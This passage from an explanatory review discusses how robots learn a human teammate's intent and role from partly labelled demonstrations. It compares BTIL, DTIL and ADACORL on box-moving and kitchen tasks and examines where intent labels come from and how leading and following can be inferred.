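The sums run over the available actions. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical and reaches 0.69 if they have no action in common. Suppose Alice goes right 90% of the time and left 10%, and the learned policy gives each direction 50%. The average m is then 70% right and 30% left, and the divergence is about 0.10.

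Seo and Unhelkar averaged the divergence over all combinations of state and intent, weighting each by how often it occurred in the training runs. A low average therefore means that the learned policy is accurate where the teams often went, but it is weak evidence of accuracy elsewhere in the room. Neither measure tests the learned policy by having it carry out the task.

### Simulated teammates

Seo and Unhelkar simulated both teammates so the correct answers would be known, using noisily rational policies and intent dynamics they designed. They generated 200 training runs and 100 test runs for each task. Each run ended when the pair finished the task or reached 200 steps. Alice and Rob's intents were misaligned in 49% of the training data for Movers, compared with 7% for Cleanup.

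Seo and Unhelkar compared BTIL with two existing methods that need labels for every run. For behavioural cloning, they trained a separate neural network for each intent to copy the recorded actions. The other method, MAGAIL, is adversarial, meaning that a second network is trained to detect its imitations. The baseline was a uniform policy, which gives all six actions the same probability. The table shows the results for Alice, averaged over five rounds of training.

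| Method | Training runs | Intent dynamics | Movers: decoding error | Movers: policy divergence | Cleanup: decoding error | Cleanup: policy divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform policy | None | Given | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Behavioural cloning | 20 labelled | Given | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| MAGAIL | 20 labelled | Given | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| BTIL | 20 labelled | Given | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
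| BTIL | 20 labelled, 180 unlabelled | Given | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Uniform policy | None | Unknown | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| BTIL | 20 labelled | Learned | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| BTIL | 20 labelled, 180 unlabelled | Learned | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.05 |

Decoding with a uniform policy (first row) recovers 71% of Alice's intents in Movers, even though the policy contains no information about her. The accuracy comes from the intent dynamics, because a uniform policy makes every action equally probable whatever her intent, and the decoder therefore picks the sequence of intents that the dynamics make most likely. The true dynamics depend on the state and both teammates' actions, which can reveal a lot about her intent. Once the pair has lifted a box, for instance, Alice's next target should be a place to put it down. Without the dynamics, the uniform policy's error rises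 to 0.72, close to the 0.80 expected from guessing among five targets.

With 20 labelled runs, BTIL halved the divergence from Alice's true policy but decoded her intents no better than the uniform policy did. One reason may be that her actions in Movers were weak evidence of her intent. If she had always taken the same action in a given situation, the uniform policy would have diverged from hers by about 0.45. The actual divergence was 0.14, so her choices must have been fairly spread out.

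Sparse tables could also mislead the decoder. Suppose that in the 20 runs, Alice visits a certain square only once while wanting box A, and she goes up. BTIL then gives every other action there a probability of 0.09 under A. If no run passed through that square with intent B, each action keeps a probability of 0.17 under B. If Alice later goes right from that square while still wanting A, the step favors B by a factor of almost two, even though BTIL has no data on B there. Errors like this can cancel out the decoder's gains from correct rows.

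Adding 180 unlabelled runs cut the error from 0.30 to 0.15 for Alice and from 0.27 to 0.16 for Rob. BTIL had the true dynamics in these tests, so it could infer many of the missing intents and use them to improve its estimate of the policy. The improved estimate then provided evidence about intent that the dynamics alone did not.

When BTIL had to learn the dynamics as well, the same 180 runs reduced decoding error only slightly, from 0.31 to 0.30 for Alice and from 0.35 to 0.33 for Rob. The error with 20 labelled runs was about 0.3 in both settings, so the quality of the first guesses can't explain the difference. Learned dynamics are estimated from the same inferred intents as the policy, so a mistaken intent distorts both, whereas given dynamics stay correct however badly BTIL fills in a run. The dynamics also need more data, because their table is far larger than the policy's.

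The policy estimate still improved, with the divergence for Alice falling from 0.07 to 0.04. Even when BTIL can't infer Alice's intent, an unlabelled step brings every intent's row closer to her average behaviour, and usually closer to the truth. But it provides little information about how the rows differ, and decoding depends on those differences.

In Cleanup, the extra runs did not change the decoding error when BTIL had the true dynamics. Seo and Unhelkar reason that decoding was already too good for more runs to improve it. Without the true dynamics, Alice's error fell from 0.54 to 0.42, a larger improvement than in Movers, but it was still far above the 0.09 that BTIL reached with the true dynamics.

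Behavioural cloning decoded slightly better than BTIL in Cleanup. Seo and Unhelkar suggest that this task needs less coordination, and that decoding tests only the states in the test runs, whereas the divergence covers the whole state space. The second reason is hard to reconcile with their weighting of the divergence, which ignores combinations that never occur in training. Behavioural cloning may also have done better because its neural network can apply what it learns about one square to similar squares, which BTIL's tables cannot do.

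In a further test, reported in an appendix, all 200 runs had labels and BTIL had the true dynamics. The divergence in Movers fell to 0.03 for both teammates, the best result. Yet the decoding error was 0.18 for Alice and 0.23 for Rob, worse than when only 20 of the 200 runs had labels. Seo and Unhelkar do not discuss this reversal. They also give no spread for the fully labelled results, so it may be partly chance. Sparse rows could also contribute. A labelled step adds data to only one intent's row, while an unlabelled step is shared among several, so with unlabelled runs the decoder would less often compare a row that has data with an empty one. In the appendix's other tests, more labels generally improved both measures, and unlabelled runs helped most when few runs had labels.

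### Runs with people

For the second dataset, Seo and Unhelkar recruited 33 participants at Rice University. Each played Alice in a web browser, while the same kind of AI policy as in the simulations controlled Rob. After a tutorial and two practice sessions for each task, every participant completed two recorded sessions of Movers and three of Cleanup. This produced 66 runs of Movers, averaging 68 steps, and 99 runs of Cleanup, averaging 40. The researchers trained on two thirds of the runs and tested on the rest.

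A person's true policy is unknown, so decoding error was the only available measure. BTIL had to learn the intent dynamics from the data, as it would in practice. Every version trained on the same runs, and only the share of runs with intent labels varied.

| Share of labels | Movers: decoding error | Cleanup: decoding error |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.42 |
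| Random baseline | 0.72 | 0.77 |

In a typical Movers run of 68 steps, the decoder is wrong on about 10 steps at an error of 0.14 and about 14 at an error of 0.20. Leaving out four fifths of the labels therefore added about four wrong steps per run. It raised the error by roughly 40% in both tasks, which is modest given how much labelling it saves.

These figures do not show how much the unlabelled runs helped, because Seo and Unhelkar did not train another version on the labelled fifth alone, which in Movers is about nine runs. They made that kind of comparison only with simulated teams.

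Cleanup was harder to decode than Movers, probably in part because it had less training data for each combination of state and intent. Cleanup had about 2,600 training steps, compared with about 3,000 in Movers, but more than twice as many combinations.

More surprisingly, BTIL inferred people's intents more accurately than those of simulated movers. Its error on the human data was 0.20 with about nine labelled runs and 35 unlabelled ones. On simulated teams, its error for Alice was 0.30 with 20 labelled and 180 unlabelled runs. BTIL had to learn the dynamics in both cases, and the amount of data can't explain the difference. People may have walked more directly to their targets than the simulated Alice did, and their intents were misaligned with Rob's in only 17% of the data. The way the experiment recorded intent may also have made people's intents easier to infer.

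### How participants reported their intent

To label every step with what the participant wanted at the time, Seo and Unhelkar used a destination-selection interface. Every five steps, or sooner if a box changed state, a translucent layer covered the room and the action buttons stopped working until the participant clicked on a destination. A red circle then marked the choice. Participants could also open the interface if they changed their minds. On average, it appeared 15 times in a Movers run and 10 times in a Cleanup run, or about once every four or five steps.

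Participants could pick up or put down a box only at the destination they had marked. This gave them a reason to mark their destinations truthfully, since someone who clicked carelessly would reach a box and be unable to lift it. The screen also showed each person's best score and an instruction to finish as soon as possible, which discouraged wandering.

The labels are still reports, and each one applies to every step until the next. If Alice changes her mind just after a prompt and does not press the button, her label can be wrong for several steps. If a decoder detected the change at once, its correct predictions for those steps would be scored as errors.

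The interface may also have changed what people did. Someone who has to name a destination every few steps may stick to one target more firmly than someone who can switch freely between two boxes. Each pause gave participants time to see where Rob was going and adjust their plans to his, which could have reduced the number of misaligned intents. The restriction on lifting also prevented Alice from grabbing a nearer box on impulse without declaring it first. These effects would make intents more consistent and easier to decode than in ordinary teamwork.

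Seo and Unhelkar report no comparison with people who worked without prompts. Runs without prompts would have no labels, but comparing their length or the paths people took could show whether the prompts affected behaviour. In their later study of the Socratic coach, Seo and colleagues kept the prompts and added a replay after each run, in which participants could correct destinations they had reported wrongly. This helps with late or careless labels, but not with any effect of the prompts on behaviour.

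### Decoding intents and finishing the task

*Automated Task-Time Interventions to Improve Teamwork using Imitation Learning* (Seo, Han and Unhelkar, 2023) introduced the version of Movers with a truck and a limited view for each teammate. The truck stands between Alice and Rob at the start, so neither knows where the other is going. The list of intents shrinks to four: three boxes and the truck. The researchers trained BTIL on up to 500 simulated runs and gave it a view of the whole room, as a coach might have. Using only the part of the run seen so far, the learned models identified more than 80% of the teammates' intents. This result better indicates what a robot could know in time to act than the 2022 figures, which came from decoding complete runs.

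*Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* uses the same version of Movers to compare BTIL with its neural-network successor, DTIL. Here the methods trained on only 50 simulated runs and were given what each teammate could see. Seo and Unhelkar also tested the learned policies on the task itself. The score falls by one point per step and a run ends after 150 steps, so a team that fails to deliver all the boxes gets −150.

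| Method | Models intent? | Intents decoded correctly (Alice, Rob) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | Yes | – | −99 |
| BTIL | Yes | 90%, 91% | −150 |
| DTIL, 20% labels | Yes | 78%, 78% | −99 |
| DTIL, no labels | Yes | – | −108 |
| Independent IQ-Learn | No | – | −107 |
| MA-OptionGAIL, 20% labels | Yes | 35%, 46% | −150 |
| Behavioural cloning | No | – | −150 |

BTIL decoded intents best but had the worst possible score. The decoding figure comes from a model with 20% of the labels. Seo and Unhelkar do not state the label share behind BTIL's score, so the two figures may come from different models. Their explanation for the low score, compounding error, applies in either case. According to the extended version of *Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations*, they fitted BTIL's tables to the new task by numbering every possible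 observation. Each teammate has about a million possible observations, while 50 runs of about 99 steps contain only about 5,000 steps.

Unfamiliar observations harm decoding much less than they harm control. If the tables have no data on one of Alice's steps, that step gives no evidence about her target, but the decoder can rely on the steps before and after it. A wrong guess also doesn't affect where she goes next, because the demonstrator has already made every move. When BTIL controls the team, both teammates' errors compound, and the two must still meet at a box before either can lift it.

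The reverse happened with Independent IQ-Learn, which applies DTIL's imitation algorithm to each teammate separately, with no representation of intent. It scored −107 and DTIL without labels scored −108, so modelling intent didn't improve the score in this task. Seo and Unhelkar think the task is simple enough for a learner to pick up one good way of doing it and ignore the others. Inferring intent and performing well are therefore separate abilities, and a high score doesn't prove that a robot understands what its teammate wants.

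The comparison favours the neural-network methods in one respect, because Independent IQ-Learn and DTIL, unlike BTIL, could practise in the task. But practice alone was not enough. MA-OptionGAIL, an adversarial method that also models intent, scored −150 even though it could take up to 300,000 practice steps, three times as many as DTIL.

With 20% of the labels, DTIL matched the demonstrators' average score of −99. Its nine-point gain over the unlabelled version is weak evidence that labels improve the score, because the averages come from only three rounds of training and the labelled version's scores had a spread of 14 points. The clearer effect of the labels is that they let Seo and Unhelkar measure decoding accuracy, which isn't possible without them because nothing ties DTIL's learned intents to particular boxes.

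In Flood, a second task in which a police car and a fire engine rescue people, the demonstrators saved 4.6 people on average. Independent IQ-Learn saved 5.6, DTIL without labels saved 5.4, and DTIL with 20% of the labels saved 4.9, the closest of the three to the demonstrators. A model meant to predict what a particular teammate will do needs to copy that teammate's less effective habits too, so scoring higher than the demonstrators can mean that the model has missed those habits.

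BTIL does better when it has to act for only a short time. For the Socratic coach, Seo and colleagues trained it on 160 runs of the partially observable Movers with people, using 30% of the intent labels. They then fixed an intent, ran the learned policy 1,000 times and checked whether it completed the corresponding part of the task within 20 steps. It succeeded 99.6% of the time when the target was the truck, but only 69% to 75% of the time when it was a box. In most failures it completed nothing, and in the rest it did something that belonged to a different intent. A full run requires three boxes and three trips to the truck, so even a moderate failure rate on each part makes the whole run less likely to succeed.

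The coach doesn't carry boxes, so it can use a model that would perform poorly as a teammate. In a randomized trial with 60 participants, teams with the coach scored 90.8 on average, compared with 78.6 for teams without it. The score is 150 minus one point for each step and each interruption. The coach interrupted about four times per run, so coached teams finished about 16 steps sooner.

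## What do intent labels add, and how many are needed?

Without labels, DTIL moved the boxes almost as quickly as the demonstrators, but nothing showed which learned category stood for which box. Labels can name the categories and help a learner choose between explanations that fit the recorded actions about equally well. They also make its estimates more accurate when data are scarce. A dozen labels may be enough to name five categories, but the other two uses usually require far more.

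### Naming the categories

Suppose Rob has recordings of Alice at work but no labels. To get the probability of the recorded actions, a model with five categories of intent adds up every sequence of categories she could have gone through:

P(actions) = Σ over all sequences of [b(x₁) × π(a₁ | s₁, x₁) × T(x₂ | x₁, …) × π(a₂ | s₂, x₂) × …]

Swapping categories 1 and 2 everywhere (in the starting probabilities, the policy and the intent dynamics) only reorders the terms of the sum, so the total stays the same. Five categories can be ordered in 5! = 120 ways, and all 120 versions of the model fit unlabelled data equally well. A symmetric prior, which treats every category alike, does not distinguish between them. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Methods and the Label Switching Problem* (Jasra, Holmes and Stephens, 2005) describes this symmetry in models that sort data into hidden groups, and notes that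 it also affects hidden Markov models, in which the group changes over time. If Alice and Rob each have their own list of intents, there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 equivalent versions.

All these versions make the same predictions about actions. Rob could correctly predict that Alice will step left even though nothing in his model connects category 3 with "fetch the left box". He can do without that connection if he needs only her next step, but not if he has to tell her which box he thinks she wants, or if a designer has written a separate behaviour for each box.

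The symmetry also causes problems for methods that average over many possible models. Jasra and colleagues show this with measurements of 1,000 crabs that may belong to two subspecies. Averaging over both ways of numbering the groups gave every crab a probability of about one half of being in group 1, even though the results contained clear evidence of two groups. BTIL avoids this problem by returning a single estimate, but without labels its numbering is arbitrary. A developer could name the categories by checking which box each one leads to, if each leads to only one.

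Naming intents takes few labels if the categories are right. Dan, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Semi-Supervised Learning*, use unlabelled data to find the categories and labelled data to match them to names. In the simplest case, the five intents are equally common and easy to tell apart, and someone labels randomly chosen steps until each intent has come up at least once. This takes 5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) ≈ 11.4 labels on average, or about 6.4 if the last intent gets its name by elimination.

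For K categories, the number of labels needed grows in proportion to K log K. Dan and colleagues prove that this rate is also sufficient when categories overlap and the unlabelled data reveal them only roughly, as long as the correct label is clearly the most common one in each category. But their theorem is a poor guide to how many labels to collect. To name five equally common categories by majority vote with 95% certainty, the formula requires 438 labels, even if every label in a category agrees.

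The calculation also assumes that labels are independent. Alice keeps the same target for many steps, so eleven consecutive labels could all refer to one box. However, a single successful run, labelled throughout, should include all three boxes and the flag. Only the fifth target, putting a box back where it came from, might then have to be identified by elimination.

### Several hidden factors at once

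Labels help more when the unlabelled data lead a model to the wrong categories. Experiments with the Factorial Agent Markov Model, in which behaviour depends on several hidden factors, give an idea of how much. Before scoring a model trained without labels, Orlov-Savko and colleagues matched its categories to the true ones in the way that gave the lowest decoding error. Any gain from labels therefore comes from better categories or better estimates, not from naming the categories.

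The experiments used three simulated tasks. In RoadWorld, a pedestrian walks to one of two bus stops and prefers one side of the road. In BoxWorld, a rescuer collects first-aid kits near radioactive areas. Urgency determines whether the rescuer avoids the radiation, and fatigue makes the rescuer's choices more random, much like a lower β. TeamBoxWorld replaces urgency with trust in a drone, which the rescuer sends out only if trust is high. Each model trained on 100 runs and received the true dynamics of the hidden factors. The table gives the decoding error on 100 new runs.

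| Task | Hidden factors | No labels | 25% labelled | All labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadWorld | Bus stop, side of the road | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| BoxWorld, factors fixed during a run | Urgency, fatigue | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| BoxWorld, factors changing | Urgency, fatigue | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| TeamBoxWorld, factors changing | Fatigue, trust | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The first 25 labelled runs brought most of the improvement in every task, but in the two rescue tasks the error stayed above 0.2 even with a full set of labels. Labels improve the model of how a rescuer behaves, but they cannot add information to the actions in a new run, and a rested rescuer and a slightly tired one often take the same step.

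Each extra factor can also need its own labels. Suppose Alice has five possible targets and is either willing or unwilling to follow Rob, which makes ten combinations. Labels that record only her target do not identify which category means "willing". If the model has a separate table for every combination, the two categories can be swapped independently for each target, so 2⁵ = 32 versions of the model fit equally well. An observer may be able to see which box Alice wants, but not how far she trusts Rob. Orlov-Savko and colleagues suggest using bodily signals, such as pupil size, eyelid closure and brain activity, to label such states. In their experiments, the labels covered all the factors, so the results do not show what happens when only one factor has labels.

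A model's structure can make up for some missing labels. In TeamBoxWorld with 25% of the labels, a model that kept the two factors separate learned a policy closer to the true one (a divergence of 0.62) than a model that merged them into one factor with a value for each combination (1.03).

### Labels combined with expert knowledge

A developer can also supply structure directly by stating facts about how people do the task. *Semi-Supervised Learning of Decision-Making Models for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Unhelkar, Li and Shah, 2019) introduced ADACORL, a system that learns an Agent Markov Model of a person from partly labelled demonstrations and the developer's statements. ADACORL then uses the model to plan the robot's actions every 0.3 seconds.

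They tested it in a kitchen where a person makes sandwiches, moving between three cabinets and two cooking areas. These five places are the possible intents. In one task, the robot pours four drinks on the same table while keeping out of the person's way. In the other, the robot hands over a missing ingredient three times, so it must predict which cooking area the person will go to and when.

The training data for each task were 16 simulated sequences of about 200 steps. Labelling all of them took about 3,200 labels. ADACORL used labels for four sequences, or about 800, and roughly ten statements from the developer, which could take three forms:

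- the person never goes from one given place to certain others;
- after a given place, two others are equally likely;
- the person spends at least a certain time at a given place.

A second version added the statement that the next intent depends only on the previous one. For each version, the researchers trained ten models, kept the one with the lowest test error and simulated 32 runs of teamwork. The ablation, a version without the statements, had the same 800 labels. The hand-written model was based on the rules that controlled the simulated person.

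| Model | Labels | Developer's statements | Drinks: reward | Drinks: steps with safety stop | Handover: reward | Handovers out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | None | Whole model | −213.8 | 0.03 | −163.8 | 2.0 |
| Fully labelled | 3,200 | None | −223.6 | 0.94 | −174.1 | 1.4 |
| ADACORL, first version | 800 | About 10 | −184.5 | 0.09 | −174.4 | 1.5 |
| ADACORL, second version | 800 | About 10, and one on what affects the next intent | −208.9 | 0.03 | −168.4 | 1.7 |
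| Ablation | 800 | None | −252.4 | 3.5 | −173.9 | 1.4 |

Without the statements, the advantage over full labelling disappeared. In the drinks task, the ablation earned the lowest reward and spent the most time in safety stops. In the handover task, it did as well as the fully labelled model, so the other 2,400 labels gave no visible benefit there.

The handover results also suggest that the statements helped because they applied to sequences of intents that never occurred in training. Half of the test runs contained such sequences. More labels on the training runs could not show what happens in them, but a rule about which place can follow which still applies. The statements roughly halved the divergence between the learned and true intent dynamics, from 0.069 to 0.035 in the first version and 0.030 in the second, but made almost no difference to the policy's accuracy. In the box task, a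 similar rule would be that after lifting a box, Alice's next target is a place to put it down. This rule would correct a large share of BTIL's dynamics table, which is otherwise almost empty.

Unhelkar and colleagues then had nine people do the handover task twice with each of three models. The second version of ADACORL achieved 2.9 handovers on average, the hand-written model 2.2 and the fully labelled model 1.4, a statistically significant difference. The two learned models were trained on recordings of three other people, which the researchers labelled themselves. ADACORL had labels for a quarter of the sequences. The hand-written model had done best in the simulated version of this task, but it did worse than ADACORL here because it described the simulated person.

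Together with the simulations, the result is better evidence for the ten statements than for using fewer labels. ADACORL had expert knowledge as well as a quarter of the labels, while the fully labelled model had no expert knowledge. The study with people did not include the ablation, and neither experiment tested a model with both the statements and all the labels, so the results do not show that a quarter of the labels works better than all of them.

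### When unlabelled runs do harm

Unlabelled runs can make a model less accurate, not just fail to improve it. In *Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models*, Cozman and colleagues (2003) showed that when a model makes a false assumption about how the data arise, adding unlabelled data can raise the error even where adding more labelled data would lower it.

Suppose a model of Alice has two intents, box A and box B, and records three facts about each short run: whether she first steps left or right, and whether she pauses at each of two later points. She steps left 80% of the time if she wants A and right 80% of the time if she wants B. Her pauses don't depend on her target. In half of the runs she is tired and pauses at both points, and in the other half she pauses at neither. The model has no variable for tiredness and wrongly assumes that the two pauses are independent for a given intent.

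If the model uses its two categories for the targets, it gives every unlabelled run a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. It could instead use them for Alice's pace, with each pause having a 10% chance in category A and a 90% chance in category B. An unlabelled run then has a probability of 0.5 × (0.9² + 0.1²) / 2 = 0.205, which is higher because this version accounts for the correlation between the pauses. Each unlabelled run therefore favours pace, the wrong meaning for the categories, by a factor of 1.64.

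A labelled run favours the right meaning by a factor of about 3.4 on average, since Alice is as likely to want A when tired as when rested. But once there are more than about 2.5 unlabelled runs for each labelled one, the version based on pace fits the whole data set better. A decoder that relied on her first step would be right about her target 80% of the time, compared with 50% for one that relied on her pace.

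In this example, adding a second hidden factor for tiredness, which the Factorial Agent Markov Model allows, would fix the problem. A developer who doesn't know what is missing can count each unlabelled run as only a fraction of a run, which limits both the harm and the benefit from those runs. To see whether the unlabelled runs help, the developer can also train one model on the labelled runs alone and another on all the runs, then test both on labelled runs that neither has used. *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (2021) uses such comparisons to measure how false assumptions change the value of each type of data.

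BTIL's tests with simulated teams were unlikely to expose this problem because the simulated teammates had the kind of policy and intent dynamics that BTIL assumes. The problem is more likely with people, but the experiment with people did not include the comparison that would reveal it.

### Where labels come from

The most direct way to get a label is to ask the person during the task, as with the destination prompts in the box experiments, but the answer may come late and the question may change the person's behaviour. Labelling a recording afterwards leaves the task undisturbed but usually relies on someone else's judgement. An annotator who has seen Alice pick up box B may also label her earlier steps with that intention, even if she hadn't yet formed it.

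Other evidence can help the annotator. For *HEIR* (2026), a data set of people making requests to robots, annotators used speech, measured gaze and the visual scene to identify what each person wanted, and marked the moments that supported their judgement. GPT-5.6 then described the subgoal of each part of the robot's response and how to tell when it was complete. The researchers checked every episode against the recordings. Speech makes intent easier to identify here than in the box task, where Alice cannot say what she wants.

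The easiest method is to infer labels from outcomes, for instance by labelling every step before a pickup with the box Alice picked up. If she walks five steps towards A, changes her mind and takes four steps to B, this rule labels all nine steps B, and five of them are wrong. These errors make the estimate of her policy less accurate. They also remove the change of mind from the data, so the learned intent dynamics underestimate how often she changes her mind.

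Automatic annotation can have the same weakness. *From Foundation to Application* (2026) uses a vision-language model to divide videos of robots handling objects into subtasks. The model starts a new subtask only when the object changes, the type of action changes or a long pause marks a new subgoal. This rule suits robot demonstrations, but it might not mark a new subtask if Alice turned from one box to another with empty hands and without stopping.

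Vision-language models are fairly accurate at labelling visible movements. In *Action Intent as a Bridge*, Xia, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to label videos of people handling objects. Professional annotators judged 96.4% of its "grasp" labels and 82.4% of its "move" labels correct, and corrected the rest. *Physical Words* (2026) found that labels from a GPT model matched human labels for 95% of 500 sampled actions. The model's errors mostly involved ambiguous or incidental movements. For example, it could mistake a finger tapping the table during a pause for pressing a button.

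We can learn little from these figures about how well the models would label Alice's target. Xia and colleagues use "intent" to mean the direction the hand will move within the next second and whether it will grasp or release something. In the box task, that would be closer to an action. *I See What You Want* (2026) comes nearer to the problem. It pairs each action of a remotely operated robot with the immediate mission the action serves, and tests whether a model can infer both before the action is complete. Even so, agreement between a model and human annotators shows only that they interpret a recording in the same way. To find out whether they are right about a hidden intent, researchers would have to compare their labels with what the person reported wanting.

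Labels also depend on how researchers define them. *FocusVLA* (2026) derives intent labels from a robot's recorded path. These labels agree with human annotations at an F1 score of 82.9%, which accounts for both missed and false labels. Two other definitions changed 45.2% and 27.6% of the labels, but the robot performed about as well with them. Good performance is therefore weak evidence that labels are correct.

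### Which steps to label

If people can label only part of the data, choosing that part at random may waste effort. In *SAGE*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed a way to choose which demonstrations to label when robots carry out tasks in stages, such as pressing three buttons in a fixed order. For each frame of an unlabelled demonstration, the algorithm finds the most similar frame in a labelled one. It measures the distance between the two demonstrations by the frame with the worst match. It then repeatedly picks the demonstration that most reduces the largest remaining distance, so that the labelled set covers unusual runs as well as common ones.

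People labelled the chosen demonstrations, and a model trained on them labelled the rest. With about 13% of the demonstrations labelled by hand (roughly 20 to 26 per task), the robot still completed every run in the standard tests. Wu and colleagues also softened the labels around each change of stage. If the transition covers two steps on either side, the label is 75% old stage one step before the change, 50% each at the change, and 75% new stage one step after it. Fractional labels would also suit BTIL, which already uses fractional counts. They could account for people reporting a new target slightly late.

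The selection method may not transfer so well to Alice. It compares runs by what the camera records, but two runs can look almost identical while she is heading for different boxes. Once one of them had a label, the method would treat the other as covered. The robot's stages were also much easier to infer than a person's choice of box, because they always came in the same order.

When a model labels the remaining data, training on those labels can also reinforce the model's errors. In *Old Experience, New Lessons*, Li, Della Santina and Kober (2026) used later versions of a robot's policy to suggest better actions for its earlier recordings. They accepted suggestions on which several versions agreed, but warn that training can still reinforce an error that the versions share. They therefore treated each suggestion as the centre of a range of acceptable actions. With the same human feedback,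 this raised success at picking tomatoes from 40% to 80%. There is no such range between two boxes, but a learner can keep its uncertainty by splitting a step between intents, as BTIL does but DTIL does not.

Labels can also be given for individual steps. In the example with two boxes and a 10% chance of switching, a label for A at one step makes A 90% likely at the next, 82% likely two steps away and 66% likely five steps away, even before the learner considers Alice's actions. Labels on neighbouring steps therefore largely repeat each other. ADACORL's 800 labels came from only four sequences, so they probably held much less information than 800 labels from different runs would have. However, consecutive labels show exactly when a person switched.

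According to *Missing Bridges* (2026), most methods that let an imitation learner choose its own training data request new demonstrations, often in situations where the learner is likely to fail. A learner that requests intent labels could choose the steps where its estimate of the intent is least certain, but it would need to identify the cause of that uncertainty. If Rob has rarely seen Alice cross a certain part of the room, a label there helps him learn how she behaves depending on which box she wants. If two boxes stand in the same corner and she walks the same way to either, a label identifies her target in that run but won't help him infer it from her path next time.

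## Can a robot learn a teammate's role as well as the goal?

An intent label records that Alice is heading for the left box, but not whether she chose it herself or went along after seeing Rob turn towards it. These are different roles, where a role is the part she consistently plays in the team, and they show in how her behaviour depends on her partner. To learn her role, Rob has to work out what she would have done if he had acted differently.

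In the Agent Markov Model, Alice's intent dynamics give the probability of her next intent after each joint action, so they can represent this dependence. The probabilities hardly change with Rob's actions if she leads, but shift towards the box he is approaching if she follows. The table separates these cases from two others that researchers also describe with a fixed hidden variable.

| Kind | What it means for Alice | What she does if Rob changes his behaviour |
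|---|---|---|
| Leading | She chooses a box without regard to Rob's choice | Rob heads for another box, and she keeps hers |
| Following | She goes for the box Rob seems to want | Rob heads for another box, and she turns towards it |
| Division of subtasks | In Cleanup, she takes the bags on the left and leaves the others to Rob | Rob stops working on the right, and the bags there stay on the floor until the two agree on a new division |
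| Personal style | She always walks along the wall | Nothing changes |

Personal style does not depend on the partner, so it is not strictly a role. But a robot that ignores style may mistake a teammate's habit for a response to the robot's own actions.

### Leading and following

Suppose two boxes remain, one on the left and one on the right, and Alice and Rob both want the left one. Alice walks left whether she is leading and going to the box she prefers, or following Rob. Rob can tell whether she is leading or following only when his first choice differs from hers, because a leader then usually keeps going and a follower usually turns.

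Suppose Alice keeps her box in 90% of such disagreements if she is leading and in 20% if she is following. Each time she keeps it, the odds that she leads rise by a factor of 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. If Rob starts at even odds, he is 95% sure that she leads after she keeps it twice. If their first choices differ 20% of the time, he has to wait ten choices on average to see two disagreements, and he learns nothing about her role from the other eight.

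Few experiments let a robot observe ten choices per person. One run of the box task has two free choices, since only one box is left for the third. Each participant in Seo and Unhelkar's experiment completed two recorded runs, and so made four free choices. If participants had a 20% chance of disagreeing with Rob at each choice, about 41% of them (0.8⁴) would never disagree.

Some disagreements also don't show in the actions. If Alice prefers the right box but sees Rob set off to the left before she moves, she may go left from her first step. A label can still record her first choice if she gives it early enough. The experiment's destination prompts were early enough, because they appeared whenever someone picked up or put down a box, before Rob had moved towards the next target.

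BTIL does not use this evidence to work out who leads. Seo and Unhelkar assume that the learner already knows each member's role. Their intent dynamics can represent a leader or a follower, but BTIL fits a single model of Alice to everyone who played her. If half of the participants lead and half follow, the model learns that Alice keeps her box in 55% of disagreements, and it predicts 55% for the next one whatever she did before. A robot that remembered her keeping her box once would put the chance that she leads at 82%, and the chance that she keeps it next time at 77%.

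The Factorial Agent Markov Model allows a second hidden factor that stays fixed during a run, and adding one would provide that memory. A leader and a follower who want the same box can walk to it in the same way, so the two roles need separate intent dynamics but can share the rest of the model.

### Why did she give way?

Even when Alice clearly gives way to Rob, she may tend to follow, or she may have noticed that Rob's box was closer. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies the same ambiguity in language models that share a maze with a person. The model and the person each control a figure, and the team wins when either figure reaches the target. At each turn, the model moves its own figure or passes the move to the person, with or without a suggested direction. The researchers varied whose route was shorter and also measured how well each model solved mazes alone.

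GPT 5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.8 27B always began by moving their own figure when their route was shorter or the routes were equal. When the person's route was two steps shorter, these models passed the first move to the person 82.5% of the time. Command R, which solved only 22% of the mazes alone, suggested moves to the person on about 60% to 65% of turns, and the rate depended little on who was closer. A high rate of handing over moves therefore does not show by itself whether a model divides the work well or is weak at the task. The four people who played had also written the study, so the results are better evidence about the models than about teamwork with ordinary users.

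The equivalent test for Alice compares disagreements where the two boxes are equally convenient with disagreements where Rob's box is closer. If she gives way only when his box is closer, she is choosing efficiently. If she also gives way when the boxes are equally convenient, she is probably following him. This comparison leaves even fewer useful runs.

Timing is another clue, but a misleading one. *Understanding Entrainment in Human Groups* (2024) describes pairs of people whose work had to meet in the middle of a table. In seven of ten pairs, the same person led throughout, and the task determined who it was. Most participants thought one partner, the "cuber", had the harder subtask. The other was usually ready first and had to wait, so the slower partner set the pace and often seemed to lead. If Alice reaches a box first and waits, Rob cannot conclude that she chose it, because she may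 have guessed his choice and walked faster.

He, Dong and Li (2025), in *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model*, directly estimate whether a human driver is leading or following. They consider a self-driving car and a human driver who reach an intersection at about the same time. In their model, a leader expects the other driver to yield and plans on that basis. A follower allows for anything the leader might do and chooses the action with the best worst-case outcome. The self-driving car predicts where the human's car would be under each role and updates the probability of each role by Bayes' rule, as Rob does for intents. The closer a role's prediction is to the observed position, the more probable that role becomes.

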